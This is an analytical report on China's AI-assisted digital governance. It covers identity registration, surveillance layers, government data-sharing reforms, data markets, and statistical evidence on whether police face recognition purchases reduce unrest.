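# China's digital governance as a guide to the future of AI-assisted rule

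## The Chinese system and the three questions it raises

Digital governance is the use of data, networks and software to administer, monitor and steer a population. All modern states practise some of it, but the People's Republic of China has gone furthest. It ties phone numbers and online accounts to legal identities. It also runs an AI-based public surveillance system, which *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) calls the largest in the world, and employs a very large number of people to act on the results. Since 2023, its offices and police forces have also been adding language models. These AI systems are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise, classify and write, and often handle images.

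The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the party-state, run this system. The party-state calls part of this work "stability maintenance", which means preventing and suppressing protest, organised opposition and petitioning (the practice of carrying a complaint to higher authorities). It also uses much of the same equipment to find fallen trees, answer questions about business licences and catch fraudsters. The same staff, often using the same software, handle both public services and repression.

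### Who runs it

At every level of Chinese administration down to small towns, the Party leader outranks the head of government. A city's Party secretary, for example, outranks its mayor. Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, and the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee are at the top of the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). They set priorities and control appointments.

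The Party's main instrument for internal security is the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, a Party body that oversees the courts, the prosecutors and the ministries of public security, state security and justice. The sector employs close to 2.7 million people, but the local committees that supervise it are tiny. Pei (2021), in *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster*, found that a mid-sized county committee had about two dozen officials and staff in the late 2010s. These committees coordinate the security agencies, vet officials for loyalty and oversee the building of camera networks, but they run no operations of their own.

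The Ministry of Public Security is the national police. It and its local bureaus keep the identity records, run the police databases, patrol and make arrests.

The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that the agency grew out of the Party's propaganda apparatus and is still a merged body with one Party nameplate and one state nameplate. It first regulated online content, and later laws gave it powers over cybersecurity, data security and privacy. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Cowhig's *2026* (2026) translates an article in which Zhuang reports that campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items and took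 action against 170 million accounts. Those figures measure how hard the censors worked but not how much they missed.

Local governments buy and run much of the equipment. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed about 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and found officials buying heavily everywhere from the largest cities to the smallest hamlets, with coordination "partial at best". Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that the research group C4ADS has since used over 300,000 government and company procurement records to study surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records show thousands of separate purchases rather than a single national system.

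### From the identity card to the front door

Data passes through the system in a rough order, starting with identity. Under Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates, companies must demand a user's true identity before they provide a phone line, internet access, messaging or a place to publish, and must refuse service to anyone who won't give it. DigiChina's *Telephone User Real Identity Information Registration Regulations* sets out the same duty for phone companies in more detail. The state can therefore identify people even when their user names hide who they are from other users.

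In July 2025 the police added a national internet ID. A person registers once with the Ministry of Public Security and then logs in to apps with the credential it issues. After a year 40 million people held one and had used it 280 million times on some 530 apps and sites, according to 公安部网安局's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), an anniversary notice from the ministry's cyber bureau. That is about 3 percent of the population and an average of seven uses each, so most log-ins still use other methods. The scheme is officially voluntary. Platforms no longer receive the real identity of a person who logs in this way, which gives users some privacy from companies but none from the police.

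In November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and ten other bodies issued rules for a further scheme, which takes effect on 1 March 2027. People will be able to get a "distributed digital identity" on a state-controlled blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to erase. The rules encourage links to tax, transport, customs and digital currency. Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026), in *China*, warn that these links could make it far easier to connect a person's finances, movements and online activity. Nobody yet knows how many people will sign up.

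Phones and cameras, the second layer, supply raw data on locations, calls, faces and number plates. Weber counts about 700 million cameras. Network operators must keep logs for at least six months. Linking a device or a face to a name requires the identity records.

The third layer consists of police and administrative databases. The police have been trying for years to link surveillance equipment to personal records through a national network called the Golden Shield (Schwarck 2017, *Behind the Golden Shield*). *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari 2025) examines a 2018 police handbook that includes screenshots from an application in Hunan province. A single officer could look up a person's hotel stays, train and air journeys, call records and bank records, and get a warning when a "high-risk" individual arrived in the area. The officer needed a login and internal permission,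 but no court order. The handbook's designers also planned to reduce each person to one code, computed from several identifiers, to speed up searches.

A handbook shows how a system was designed, not what an average county police station had on its screens. Many officers lacked the training to enter data properly. But NetAskari's writers, who had worked as journalists in China, recall that police in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas located them surprisingly quickly.

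Chinese people chat, pay, shop and book travel through a handful of large companies' platforms, and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support. These platforms matter because they hold data and can also act on it, by deleting a post, closing an account or refusing to sell a ticket.

The last layer of the system consists of people. According to Pei's *Grid Management*, officials have divided the country into more than one million "grids", most with about 1,000 residents. Each grid has staff who mediate quarrels, check on residents and report problems. *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* cites Pei's figure of as many as 1.4 million grid managers if local governments filled every post planned in the policies. Police officers handle what the grid staff cannot, and cases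 can then go on to prosecutors, courts and prisons. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) documents that these institutions are also starting to use AI.

The eastern city of Changzhou uses these layers for a harmless purpose. It feeds 280,000 video streams, 150 drones, a telephone hotline and residents' own photographs into one network, and a report of a fallen tree or loose manhole cover reaches the responsible department in little more than ten minutes. This account comes from 央视新闻's *新思想引领新征程丨书写新时代基层治理的民生答卷* (2026). As the state broadcaster, 央视新闻 had no reason to look for a city where the system worked badly.

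The same arrangement serves preventive repression, which means acting against people or groups before they protest or organise. Pei describes how local political-legal committees identify "key individuals", among them army veterans, petitioners and members of banned sects, and coordinate surveillance of them and extra security during politically sensitive periods. For these people, checking into a hotel can be enough to prompt a police visit. Over the past few years, companies and institutes have proposed automating more of this work. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a series of plans to feed street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social-service reports into AI models that would give police early warning of trouble. These are patents and proposals, so they don't show that the systems work.

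Prevention can also be gentle. When neighbours in a Zhejiang village argued over water dripping from a sunshade, village officials settled the dispute on the spot. State media present the case as a model for the country and report that 7.1 million disputes were resolved in the first half of 2026. China now has 2,849 county centres where police, courts, labour officials and complaints offices sit together. Few people would call the sunshade case repression, but officials value the centres both for settling disputes and for keeping grievances from becoming petitions in Beijing.

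### Systems that match and systems that read

Before language models, most of the AI in this system labelled or matched things. Face recognition software turns a face in a camera image into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for photographs on file, and raises an alert if the similarity passes a threshold. A number plate reader turns a picture into characters and looks them up. A keyword filter checks a post against a list. Somebody has to decide beforehand what these tools look for, and the output shows only that a face probably belongs to a particular man or that a post contains a particular word. A person has to work out why the man is there, or whether the post is a threat or a joke.

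Such systems also fail against anything their makers did not foresee. In November 2022 protesters in Chinese cities held up blank sheets of white paper, which contained no keywords to detect. Research also favoured images over text. A CSET study of publications by China's police forces and military found far more work on computer vision than on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

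A language model can follow an instruction in ordinary words and write an answer based on text and, often, pictures. An official can ask for every complaint about unpaid wages, however it is worded, and get a summary and a draft reply. Police can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, to take Weber's example, without first having a photograph.

Xinyang, a city in Henan province, already uses a model to sort reports of local problems. A grid worker uploads a photograph and a few words. The model identifies the type of problem, an algorithm picks the office responsible, and simple cases go straight to the police or the street-management staff. 卢 and 李 (2026) also report in *为每个网格配一个不下班的管家（AI在河南）*, an article in the official Henan Daily, that an AI assistant operates in more than 10,000 neighbourhood chat groups. By August 2026 it had answered over 110,000 questions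 and gathered 2,264 reports of problems. The groups cover 1.6 million people, so the assistant had answered about one question for every fourteen residents. That is useful, but it has not yet transformed local administration.

Errors in summaries are also harder to catch than errors in face matching. An officer who doubts a face match can compare the two photographs, but a false summary reads as smoothly as a true one, and checking it means reading the documents it was supposed to save someone from reading.

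Some language models now work as AI agents, which take actions through other software as well as writing text. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced an agent system for managing cities, with Wuyishan and Yichang as its first sites. According to Weber, people there still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions.

### Complete, cheap and durable

How far could AI take this kind of rule? The question is too vague to answer until it is split into three.

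Control is complete if little escapes detection and response. Both halves count, since filming a crowd that nobody comes to disperse is not control.

Control is cheap if it needs little money and labour, so its cost has to include the officers and grid workers as well as the software. Even Weber, who expects extensive automation, describes the present system as costly and labour-intensive.

Control is durable if it helps the regime survive the death or retirement of a leader and shocks such as an epidemic, a slump or a lost war. In November 2025 Xi told the Politburo that a party unable to pass the test of the internet could not stay in power over the long term. The timing of the next succession is unclear, since as of March 2026 he had not indicated whether he would seek a fourth term as Party leader at the congress due in the second half of 2027.

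Official claims tend to treat these measures as one. Ji (2026), in *AI-empowered safety*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and calls AI a main driver. The article offers no comparison that would separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Even if Ji is right, a fall in crime does not show what the system cost or whether it would hold up in a crisis.

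The zero-covid lockdowns show how far the three can diverge. Up to late 2022 the party-state controlled where people went about as completely as any government has in peacetime. This was expensive, requiring mass testing and guards at the gates of housing compounds. Then ten people died in a fire in Ürümqi, many blamed the lockdown, and thousands protested in Shanghai and other cities, in what were probably the largest anti-government protests since 1989. The regime survived, but its near-complete control had helped to cause this shock, and it got out of the crisis by dropping the policy within weeks.

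### Template or exception

Some observers see China as a template for other governments. Weber, in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, argues that AI and other data-intensive technologies are transforming how autocrats stifle dissent, and that China's work on them could spread repression worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model* describes a government that spent decades refining central control of the internet and now promotes it abroad with products, services and financial incentives. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that China's internal security bodies also conduct diplomacy with other countries, a channel most discussions miss. If these writers are right, the price of the technology matters most. China began digitising its ministries about twenty-five years ago, but a latecomer could buy the finished product.

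Others see the Chinese system as the product of unusual state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, which depends on money, trained staff, records and discipline. China had a great deal of this capacity before it had any AI. The Party has 100 million members and an organisation in every town. Pei, whom Weber quotes at length, argues that millions of informers and spies, many of them unpaid, have done more to suppress dissent than cameras or AI. A government that bought the cameras without such a network would get footage but do little to suppress dissent.

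Chinese capacity has gaps, though. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, conclude that Xi has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy beneath him. They regard intelligentization, the official term for building AI into security and military work, as a workaround for that fragmentation and not a cure. The police are also rather unreliable, although the leadership is strong enough to discipline them on a large scale. In less than four months of 2021, a Party campaign punished 72,312 police officers for violations, by the Party's own count.

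The disagreement is over whether AI can replace staff, records and discipline or works only where they already exist. Weber expects AI to replace much of this, with agents that block journeys and robots that patrol streets. If he is right, countries that buy Chinese systems should get something like Chinese results, and China should need fewer grid workers and police as the models improve. If AI depends on existing capacity, the same systems should work poorly wherever staff are few and records poor, and in China they should mainly make existing officials more productive. The answer may also differ between layers of the system, since filtering posts takes few local staff while home visits to petitioners still require them.

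## Joining up the state's data

Chinese government offices hold vast numbers of records about people, but most offices can use only their own. These separate stores of records, called data silos, limit what AI can add to control, because one office's software cannot draw on records held by another. Chinese officials have been trying to get rid of these silos for more than a decade.

### One man in three databases

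A welder from a village in Henan might rent a room in Suzhou and go home by train for the New Year. An official might want to see his address, job and journeys together.

The police household register lists a migrant worker's address as his home village, although he spends two weeks a year there. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people live somewhere other than their registered address. A grid worker in Suzhou may have recorded the room he rents there. The social insurance office has a record of his employer, if the employer pays its contributions. The state railway company has records of his journeys, because passengers buy tickets under their identity numbers.

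The official first has to find out that these records exist. By 2022 government offices had put more than three million entries into their data catalogues. But *全国一体化政务大数据体系建设指南* (State Council General Office, 2022), the Chinese cabinet's guide to building a single government data system, conceded that the catalogues were incomplete and irregular.

Xu and Ma (2023), in *Government Data Sharing Operation Mechanism Under the Background of Digital Government*, describe a common procedure for getting permission to use data: an office applies through a sharing platform, the platform's managers check the form, and the office that holds the data decides case by case, with a good deal of discretion and often slowly.

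Nobody can match the records until then. Matching is fairly easy if every record contains a correctly typed national identity number, but the grid worker's note may have only a name and a phone number. Address formats also differ. One office writes "Building 3, Room 502" in a single field and another splits it into four. Somebody must then decide which of the two addresses to believe. The official principle is that each item should have one authoritative source, with other records used as a check. The office also has to keep repeating the match, since the welder may change jobs next month.

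Language models should help with the middle of this process. They can usually match five different versions of an address to the same room. They don't help when an office refuses to release its records.

The train journeys raise a further problem, because the railway is a company, not a government department. The 2022 guide provides for connecting companies that run public services, such as transport and electricity, only when needed. The police have much less trouble, since the application in the 2018 Hunan handbook already included train and air journeys. So a police officer may be able to see the welder's travel years before a welfare office can see who employs him.

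### Why offices keep records to themselves

A city's labour bureau takes professional guidance from the ministry and orders from the city government. The General Office admitted that this double subordination leaves responsibility for data unclear. Local rules can add to the confusion. Chongqing's *重庆市政务数据资源管理暂行办法* (2019) declares that government data belong to the state, but makes each department responsible for its own data and the department's head the first person to answer for them. Such an official can get into trouble for a leak and has little to gain from another office's success.

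Sharing is also extra work. Xu and Ma point out that departments built their computer systems for their own business, and that many have no unit, staff or budget for serving anyone else. Some ran their query service on a single server, so when it failed, the offices relying on it had to stop work.

Some offices also gain from withholding data. An office that holds the only copy of a record has to be consulted, and local officials can use control of records to hide facts from the centre. Ministries also withhold data from local governments, which struggle to get back what their own staff entered into the ministries' national systems. The General Office found that staff at the lowest level were entering the same information several times. It also found that some departments claimed their data were too sensitive for the common platform, then set up private channels with partners of their choice.

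*政府數據共享活動的結構性治理* (Chen, 2025) describes the result using two terms from economics. In a "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a resource because nobody can keep them out. In a "tragedy of the anticommons", a resource goes to waste because too many people can each block its use. The anticommons fits the welder's case better, since any one of three record-keepers can stop the official from seeing all the records.

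Even money and a mandate don't always help governments combine their departments' data. Several provinces set up state-owned companies to combine and sell government data. *a new SOE*, a briefing on reporting by the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, describes one in central China that struggled to merge departments' records because their formats were inconsistent and it was unclear who owned them.

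### A new agency and new rules

The State Council called for departments to share data in 2015 and issued interim rules in 2016. In March 2023 the government proposed a National Data Administration, which opened that October under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. The World Economic Forum's *National Data Administration* summarises the new body's remit as data infrastructure, the sharing and development of data resources, the digital economy and the national big data strategy. All 31 provinces soon had matching bodies, according to *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official progress report.

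The new National Data Administration took over coordinating smart cities and interdepartmental information sharing from the Cyberspace Administration, which kept responsibility for data security, privacy and online content. The police kept their own databases and investigative powers. The National Data Administration ranks below a full ministry, so it cannot order the Ministry of Public Security to hand anything over.

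The first national regulation devoted to sharing government data followed in 2025. Premier Li Qiang signed the regulation, which has 44 articles and took effect on 1 August. China Brief's *New Rules Advance Data-Based Governance System* quotes the Ministry of Justice's diagnosis that officials were unwilling, afraid or unable to share data.

The rules address each of these. According to Xinhua (2025), offices may no longer invent conditions that obstruct sharing, and they must answer requests within set time limits. An office may not collect data again if the shared data are good enough for its work. Higher-level departments must return data to the lower levels that need them. The rules also create a procedure for settling disputes. Trivium China's *State Council releases government data sharing regulations* (2025) adds that every department must set up a team responsible for sharing.

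China Daily reports that a department that requests data from another is now responsible for keeping the shared data secure while using it. This may be the most useful change, because an official who releases a file has less reason to fear being blamed for what another department does with it.

However, the rules exempt anything classified as a state secret or a "work secret". This gives offices that don't want to share data an obvious excuse, and probably keeps a good deal of police intelligence out of the system.

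### Shared queries and central databases

The official slogan for this design is "physically distributed but logically centralized". Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, traces it to a 2015 plan for big data. Records stay on the computers of the offices that collected them, while a shared catalogue and technical rules let other offices use them as if they were in one place. The 2022 guide lays out one national platform, 32 provincial-level platforms and one for each ministry that wants its own.

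Xu and Ma give the example of an officer deciding whether someone qualifies for a poverty allowance. The officer enters the applicant's identity details. A platform relays requests to the offices that hold social insurance, marriage, tax, housing and vehicle records, and each office sends back an answer. The platform keeps no copy.

In a central database, by contrast, the offices copy their records into one data centre, where staff can match them in advance and search them all at once. This is faster and more reliable, but one successful break-in could expose everything. Xu and Ma recommend pooling data that many offices use and that are not very sensitive, and leaving sensitive or fast-changing data where they are.

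The choice between a central copy and distributed records affects what the police could do. An officer who sends a shared query must already know whom to ask about, so the query works for watching a known petitioner but not for finding people who are not yet on any list. To find them, an analyst would need to search for, say, everyone in the city who has lost a job, has an unpaid wage claim and has just bought a ticket to Beijing. That search is easy with a central copy but hard with distributed records, and Xu and Ma list the difficulty of combining and analysing data as a weakness of the distributed model.

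The official plan uses both models. The national platform is supposed to have access to every government database, but the guide also calls for physically pooling certain basic registers, including those of the population, companies and the "credit" system, which records fines and broken obligations. One planned product is a database with one file for each person. So the "physically distributed" part of the slogan does not apply to the most basic facts about people.

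A later plan, the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), extends beyond government. It provides for common catalogue numbers, identity registration and interfaces, with pilots until 2026 and the main structure in place by 2029. Its translators at CSET read it as an attempt to make most public and personal data, and data that companies disclose, findable through a single catalogue. They also note that it doesn't name the ministries that will carry it out.

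### Counting calls

Officials measure progress mainly by the number of "calls", or requests from one system to another through the national sharing hub. By September 2022 the General Office had counted 5,951 connected departments, 13,500 kinds of data resource and more than 400 billion calls. By the end of that year the totals were 15,000 kinds of resource and more than 500 billion calls, according to *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023).

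The number of calls then almost stopped rising. *近8年来增长44倍!国家数据局:截至7月已开放有效数据集超37万个* (刘 and 刘, 2024) puts it at over 540 billion in October 2024, and Huanqiu's *《全国数据资源调查报告(2024年)》正式发布* gives the same figure for April 2025. By December 2025 the hub offered 32,000 kinds of resource. GMT8 Press' *The report shows that China's government data resource system has undergone systematic* (2025) gives the number of calls as 54 billion, almost certainly a mistranslation of 540 billion.

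Covid probably explains much of this pattern. The General Office also reported over 300 billion calls for health codes, virus tests, vaccinations and quarantine records. It did not say whether the 400 billion included these, but if so, they made up about three quarters of it. The growth in calls slowed sharply after the party-state dropped zero-covid in December 2022. Officials may also have kept reprinting an old number. Either way, 540 billion calls, nearly 400 for every inhabitant, is poor evidence of how much ordinary administration now relies on shared data.

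Another official figure is more revealing about the silos. Ministries had shared 680 million records from the national systems that they operate all the way down to the local level, or about one record for every two people in the country. Local governments had by then complained for years that they could not get such data.

Local counts are no easier to interpret. Xing (2025) reports in *打通壁垒促共享，让政务数据“跑”起来* that the city of Chuzhou, in Anhui province, has pooled 26 billion records from 60 units and supplied shared data 41.6 billion times. If Chuzhou counted calls as the national hub does, a city of about four million people would account for nearly 8 percent of the country's total. More likely, Chuzhou counts each record delivered, while the national hub counts each request. Xing's example of a man setting up a haulage business there is more informative. He got all his licences in one day,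 and had heard that it used to take half a month.

These totals do not show whether a query found the right person, whether the record was correct or whether anybody acted on the answer. They also leave out requests that offices refused and do not separate police officers' queries from those of housing clerks.

### Data exchanges and China National Data Group

Besides sharing data between offices, the party-state has tried to create a market in data. In 2020 it declared data a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Local governments set up data exchanges, supervised marketplaces where companies and public bodies can list and buy datasets. By the end of 2022 the country had 48 data-trading institutions.

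Stokols (2026), in *China's National Data Group 国家数据集团*, recounts that a manager of the first data exchange, in the south-western city of Guiyang, predicted 10 billion yuan of trade. In 2019, annual transactions were worth only about 5 million yuan. Companies did not need an exchange because they could sign contracts directly with each other, and many feared losing trade secrets or attracting regulators.

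Trade has since grown. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) puts Guiyang's volume at 2 billion yuan in 2023 and estimates that the exchanges' share of all data transactions rose from under 5 percent in 2021 to around 20 percent in 2024. The commission, which advises the US Congress, warns that such totals may include deals made elsewhere and only registered on the exchanges. Government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold at Guiyang, so much of this market is the state selling its own records.

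On 20 October 2026 the central government added a national company, China National Data Group, based in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing that Xi Jinping has championed. According to Stokols, the State Council's agency for state-owned companies holds 20 percent, the three national telecom operators 15 percent each, the two electricity grid companies 12.5 percent each and Xiong'an's development company 10 percent. Its registered capital is 30 billion yuan, about US$4.4 billion. The chairman used to run China Unicom, one of the telecom operators, and the general manager was a deputy head of the National Data Administration.

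The company is to provide data services, connect data infrastructure and supply datasets for training AI, according to Xinhua's *China establishes data-focused new central SOE to unlock data value* (2026). Xinhua's Korean service reports that Xiong'an will also be used to test new ways of moving data between regions and ministries. The company's owners include the firms with the best records of where people's phones are and how much electricity each household uses. But owning a stake does not oblige these firms to contribute their customers' records, and nobody has published terms for doing so.

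### A market or a base for control

Stokols sees the new company as an economic project, the latest attempt to get value out of data the state already holds. Much of the evidence supports him. The National Data Administration belongs to the planning agency, not the security sector. Its roughly 70 demonstration projects concentrate on fields such as logistics, satellite imaging, weather and health care. Since 2024 companies have been able to enter data on their balance sheets as an asset, and 136 listed companies had done so by the end of 2025, recording an average of about US$4 million each. At the company's inauguration, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke of opportunities in AI and new competitive advantages, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier attends inauguration of state-owned enterprise focused on data* (2026).

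The commercial aim can even discourage sharing, because a department that hopes to sell its data has a new reason not to give them away. A professor of digital governance in Beijing asked Stokols how other offices were supposed to use data if they became an asset to trade.

Hoffman argues that control and commerce go together. She examines a June 2026 plan to build AI training datasets in 19 sectors, including public security, urban governance and the credit system. The technical standards for these datasets require a "correct" viewpoint as well as good security. The data exchanges log every transaction and verify every participant, and the Data Security Law obliges them to give data to the police and state security on demand. The US commission similarly concludes that collecting and standardising data for sale also makes the data easier for the state to use.

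That last point is hard to dispute. Common identifiers and clean formats are useful to anyone with access, and in some places the plans already link the systems. Fujian's *全省一体化公共数据体系总体架构* connects the province's government data platform to its data trading platform. The legal duty is weaker evidence, because the police could already demand data from companies directly. An exchange mostly saves them from having to find out who has what. Hoffman's evidence is also mostly about datasets for training police models, which is different from live access to the welder's records.

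The strongest documentary link to the police is in the 2022 guide, which names them among the departments that are to build the basic registers, including the population register. The guide requires the national system to be able to connect with Party committees, courts, prosecutors and the military. It also calls for models that combine data from grassroots administration to give early warning of "major risks", a phrase broad enough to cover floods, failing banks and protests.

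The published documents set out instructions and capabilities, but they do not show which police databases feed the national platform, or whether police forces draw data from it in bulk or only look up one person at a time. They also do not show China National Data Group supplying any police force, though the group is less than two months old. Records of police bureaus buying bulk access would be good evidence for Hoffman's reading, as would a breakdown of the hub's calls by department.

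The police may need the new system less than other offices do, because they were linking records themselves years before the National Data Administration existed. They stand to gain mainly better information on jobs, benefits and housing, which would help them find an angry worker before he becomes a petitioner.

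## Face recognition, protest and its prevention

Face recognition lets the police match a person walking past a camera to the records they hold. This makes it very good at finding people they already have a reason to look for, but much less useful against a protest by people they don't know about.

### From camera to officer

In April 2019, police in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, spent three days installing four cameras and two phone scanners at the gates of a run-down apartment complex. The scanners collect identification codes from the phones of people passing by. The New York Times' *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) describes how the system then tried to link the faces to the phones. Once a face is linked to a phone, police can look for the person by either one.

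Software finds the face in the frame, straightens and crops it, and passes it to a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred. Engineers train the network on very large sets of photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. Masks, poor light and steep camera angles make recognition less reliable.

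The software may compare this list with those of a few hundred wanted people on a watchlist or of a whole population in a register. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a contract from August 2018 in which a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

Somebody has to decide how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Lowering that threshold helps the police catch more of the people they want, but it also catches more strangers who look like them. Searching a longer list of faces also produces more false matches. If, for illustration, the software wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons, a search for one face among 30 million would bring up about 30 wrong people.

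An alert typically shows an officer the camera image, the photograph on file and the location. The officer decides whether both pictures show the same person and whether to send anyone. Weber reports that Chinese police think of their machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that human checks prevent many mistakes, but alerts pile up while the officers work through them. If the police let the software act alone, they avoid this delay but also act on the errors that officers would have caught.

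### Finding a suspect and predicting an organiser

In a hypothetical city of 10 million residents, 100 will organise protests next year, and the police buy software to predict who they are. The software flags 90 percent of the future organisers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative and probably overstate how accurate such software is.

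The software finds 90 of the 100 organisers. It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,999,900 residents, or about 100,000 people. Only about one in 1,100 of the people it flags will organise a protest.

Suppose the police are looking for a man whose photograph they have. If cameras record all 10 million residents in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a million of them to him, it produces about ten false alerts. An officer can dismiss most of these in a few minutes by looking at the pictures. Nobody can check a prediction this way, because the people on the list have not done anything yet.

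Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a difference of kind and conclude that the perfect police state is mathematically impossible however good AI becomes. That claim is somewhat stronger than the arithmetic supports. If specificity rose to 99.99 percent, the software would flag only about 1,000 innocent people, and one flag in twelve would be correct. But the police's data may not contain enough information to predict anyone's behaviour that accurately, even though language models can now read far more of it.

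A police force can also tolerate many errors if it only visits people. A thousand officers making ten visits a day could visit 100,000 people in ten days. Anastasopoulos and Lian would answer that this gives 100,000 people a grievance, which is a fair point, though a polite visit causes a smaller grievance than an arrest.

Existing lists affect the results even more. Suppose the police keep a list of 10,000 petitioners and other suspects, and 50 of the 100 future organisers are on it. If the police run the same software on this list alone, it finds 45 organisers and wrongly flags about 100 other people, so nearly a third of the flags are right. This helps to explain why Chinese police put so much work into their registers of "key individuals". But this search can't find the other 50 organisers, who have never petitioned or come to police attention.

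Officials can find it very easy to stop protesters whose names they already have. In 2022 customers of several troubled rural banks in Henan wanted to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. This required no prediction. It lastingly damaged the health code's reputation by showing people that officials could use a public health tool against anyone who inconvenienced them.

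### What happened after police bought face recognition

*AI-tocracy* provides the best statistical evidence on whether face recognition reduces protest. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman collected 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. The incidents come from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world and sort them by type, place and date. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott.

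The economists then searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. They also gathered the companies' software registrations and export deals.

They first showed that unrest led police to buy more face recognition. About 18 extra incidents in a prefecture (usually a city and the counties around it) went with about 0.7 extra contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Measured in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely figures vary, a rise of one in unrest went with a rise of about 0.20 in face recognition purchases and about 0.43 in purchases of high-resolution cameras. Most of the increase came in the quarter right after the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

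But places with more unrest also differ from quieter ones in other ways that might explain the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that happened partly by chance. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations with each other and with unrest elsewhere. When the economists counted only the unrest that these predictors could explain, the effect on police purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

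The economists then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing purchases with later protests wouldn't have answered the question. Instead, the economists asked whether weather that usually goes with more unrest had less effect where police had already accumulated a lot of AI.

Police AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest. A one standard deviation increase in such weather normally raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more police AI, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had bought large amounts of both AI and cameras, it fell from 0.91 to about 0.34. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, so the software seems to contribute to the effect.

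Two checks support this reading. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies outside the security sector had no clear effect on the link between weather and unrest. Past unrest had no clear effect on it either, so the result probably doesn't come from another crackdown that followed earlier protests. But the main estimate is not very precise. In two of its four versions it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which means a result this large could occur up to one time in ten if the true effect were zero.

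Buying the technology also changed police hiring. A year later, departments hired significantly fewer people and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol.

The companies that won the contracts also produced more software. Two years after a firm won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it had registered about 49 percent more software products, or roughly ten more. About five of these were for commercial customers. Winning any government contract might explain some of that growth, so the economists compared these firms with winners of non-security contracts in places with similar unrest. The security suppliers still produced between four and ten more products, depending on the method, though one of the lower estimates could be due to chance.

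The likelihood that a firm would start exporting roughly tripled, but because exporting was rare, this was an increase of only 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The economists found just 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies. They see a loop in these results, in which unrest leads police to buy software, the contracts help companies make more of it, and the software makes unrest easier to suppress.

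### How strong the evidence is

The study counts unrest from news reports, and Chinese censorship could distort those counts. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that counts based on Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, show very similar levels. They also get similar results when they analyse protests, demands and threats separately, although censors presumably care more about protests.

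These answers work well if censors hide a constant share of events. They are weaker if police forces that buy face recognition also get better at keeping incidents out of the news, because reported unrest would then fall even if actual unrest did not. Social media data would not solve this problem. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) notes that researchers who collect protest material from Chinese platforms after the event mostly find the less sensitive cases.

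The weather method works only if the chosen weather affects police purchases solely through unrest. But a flood could also drain a city's budget or persuade officials to buy cameras for rescue work. The economists reduce this problem by controlling for local income and government revenue. They also report that weather alone does not strongly predict unrest, so their predictions rely heavily on protests elsewhere in China on the same day. Their published estimate of 0.38 for the effect of unrest on purchases comes from a single random draw. The median of a hundred draws was 0.24, which still shows an effect but is closer to the simple estimate of 0.20.

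For the second result, on whether AI suppresses unrest, the weather varies by chance, but cities did not acquire police AI by chance. A city that bought a lot of face recognition may also have recruited more informers or paid off more angry workers. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate, but that control does not cover the other measures a worried city government could take.

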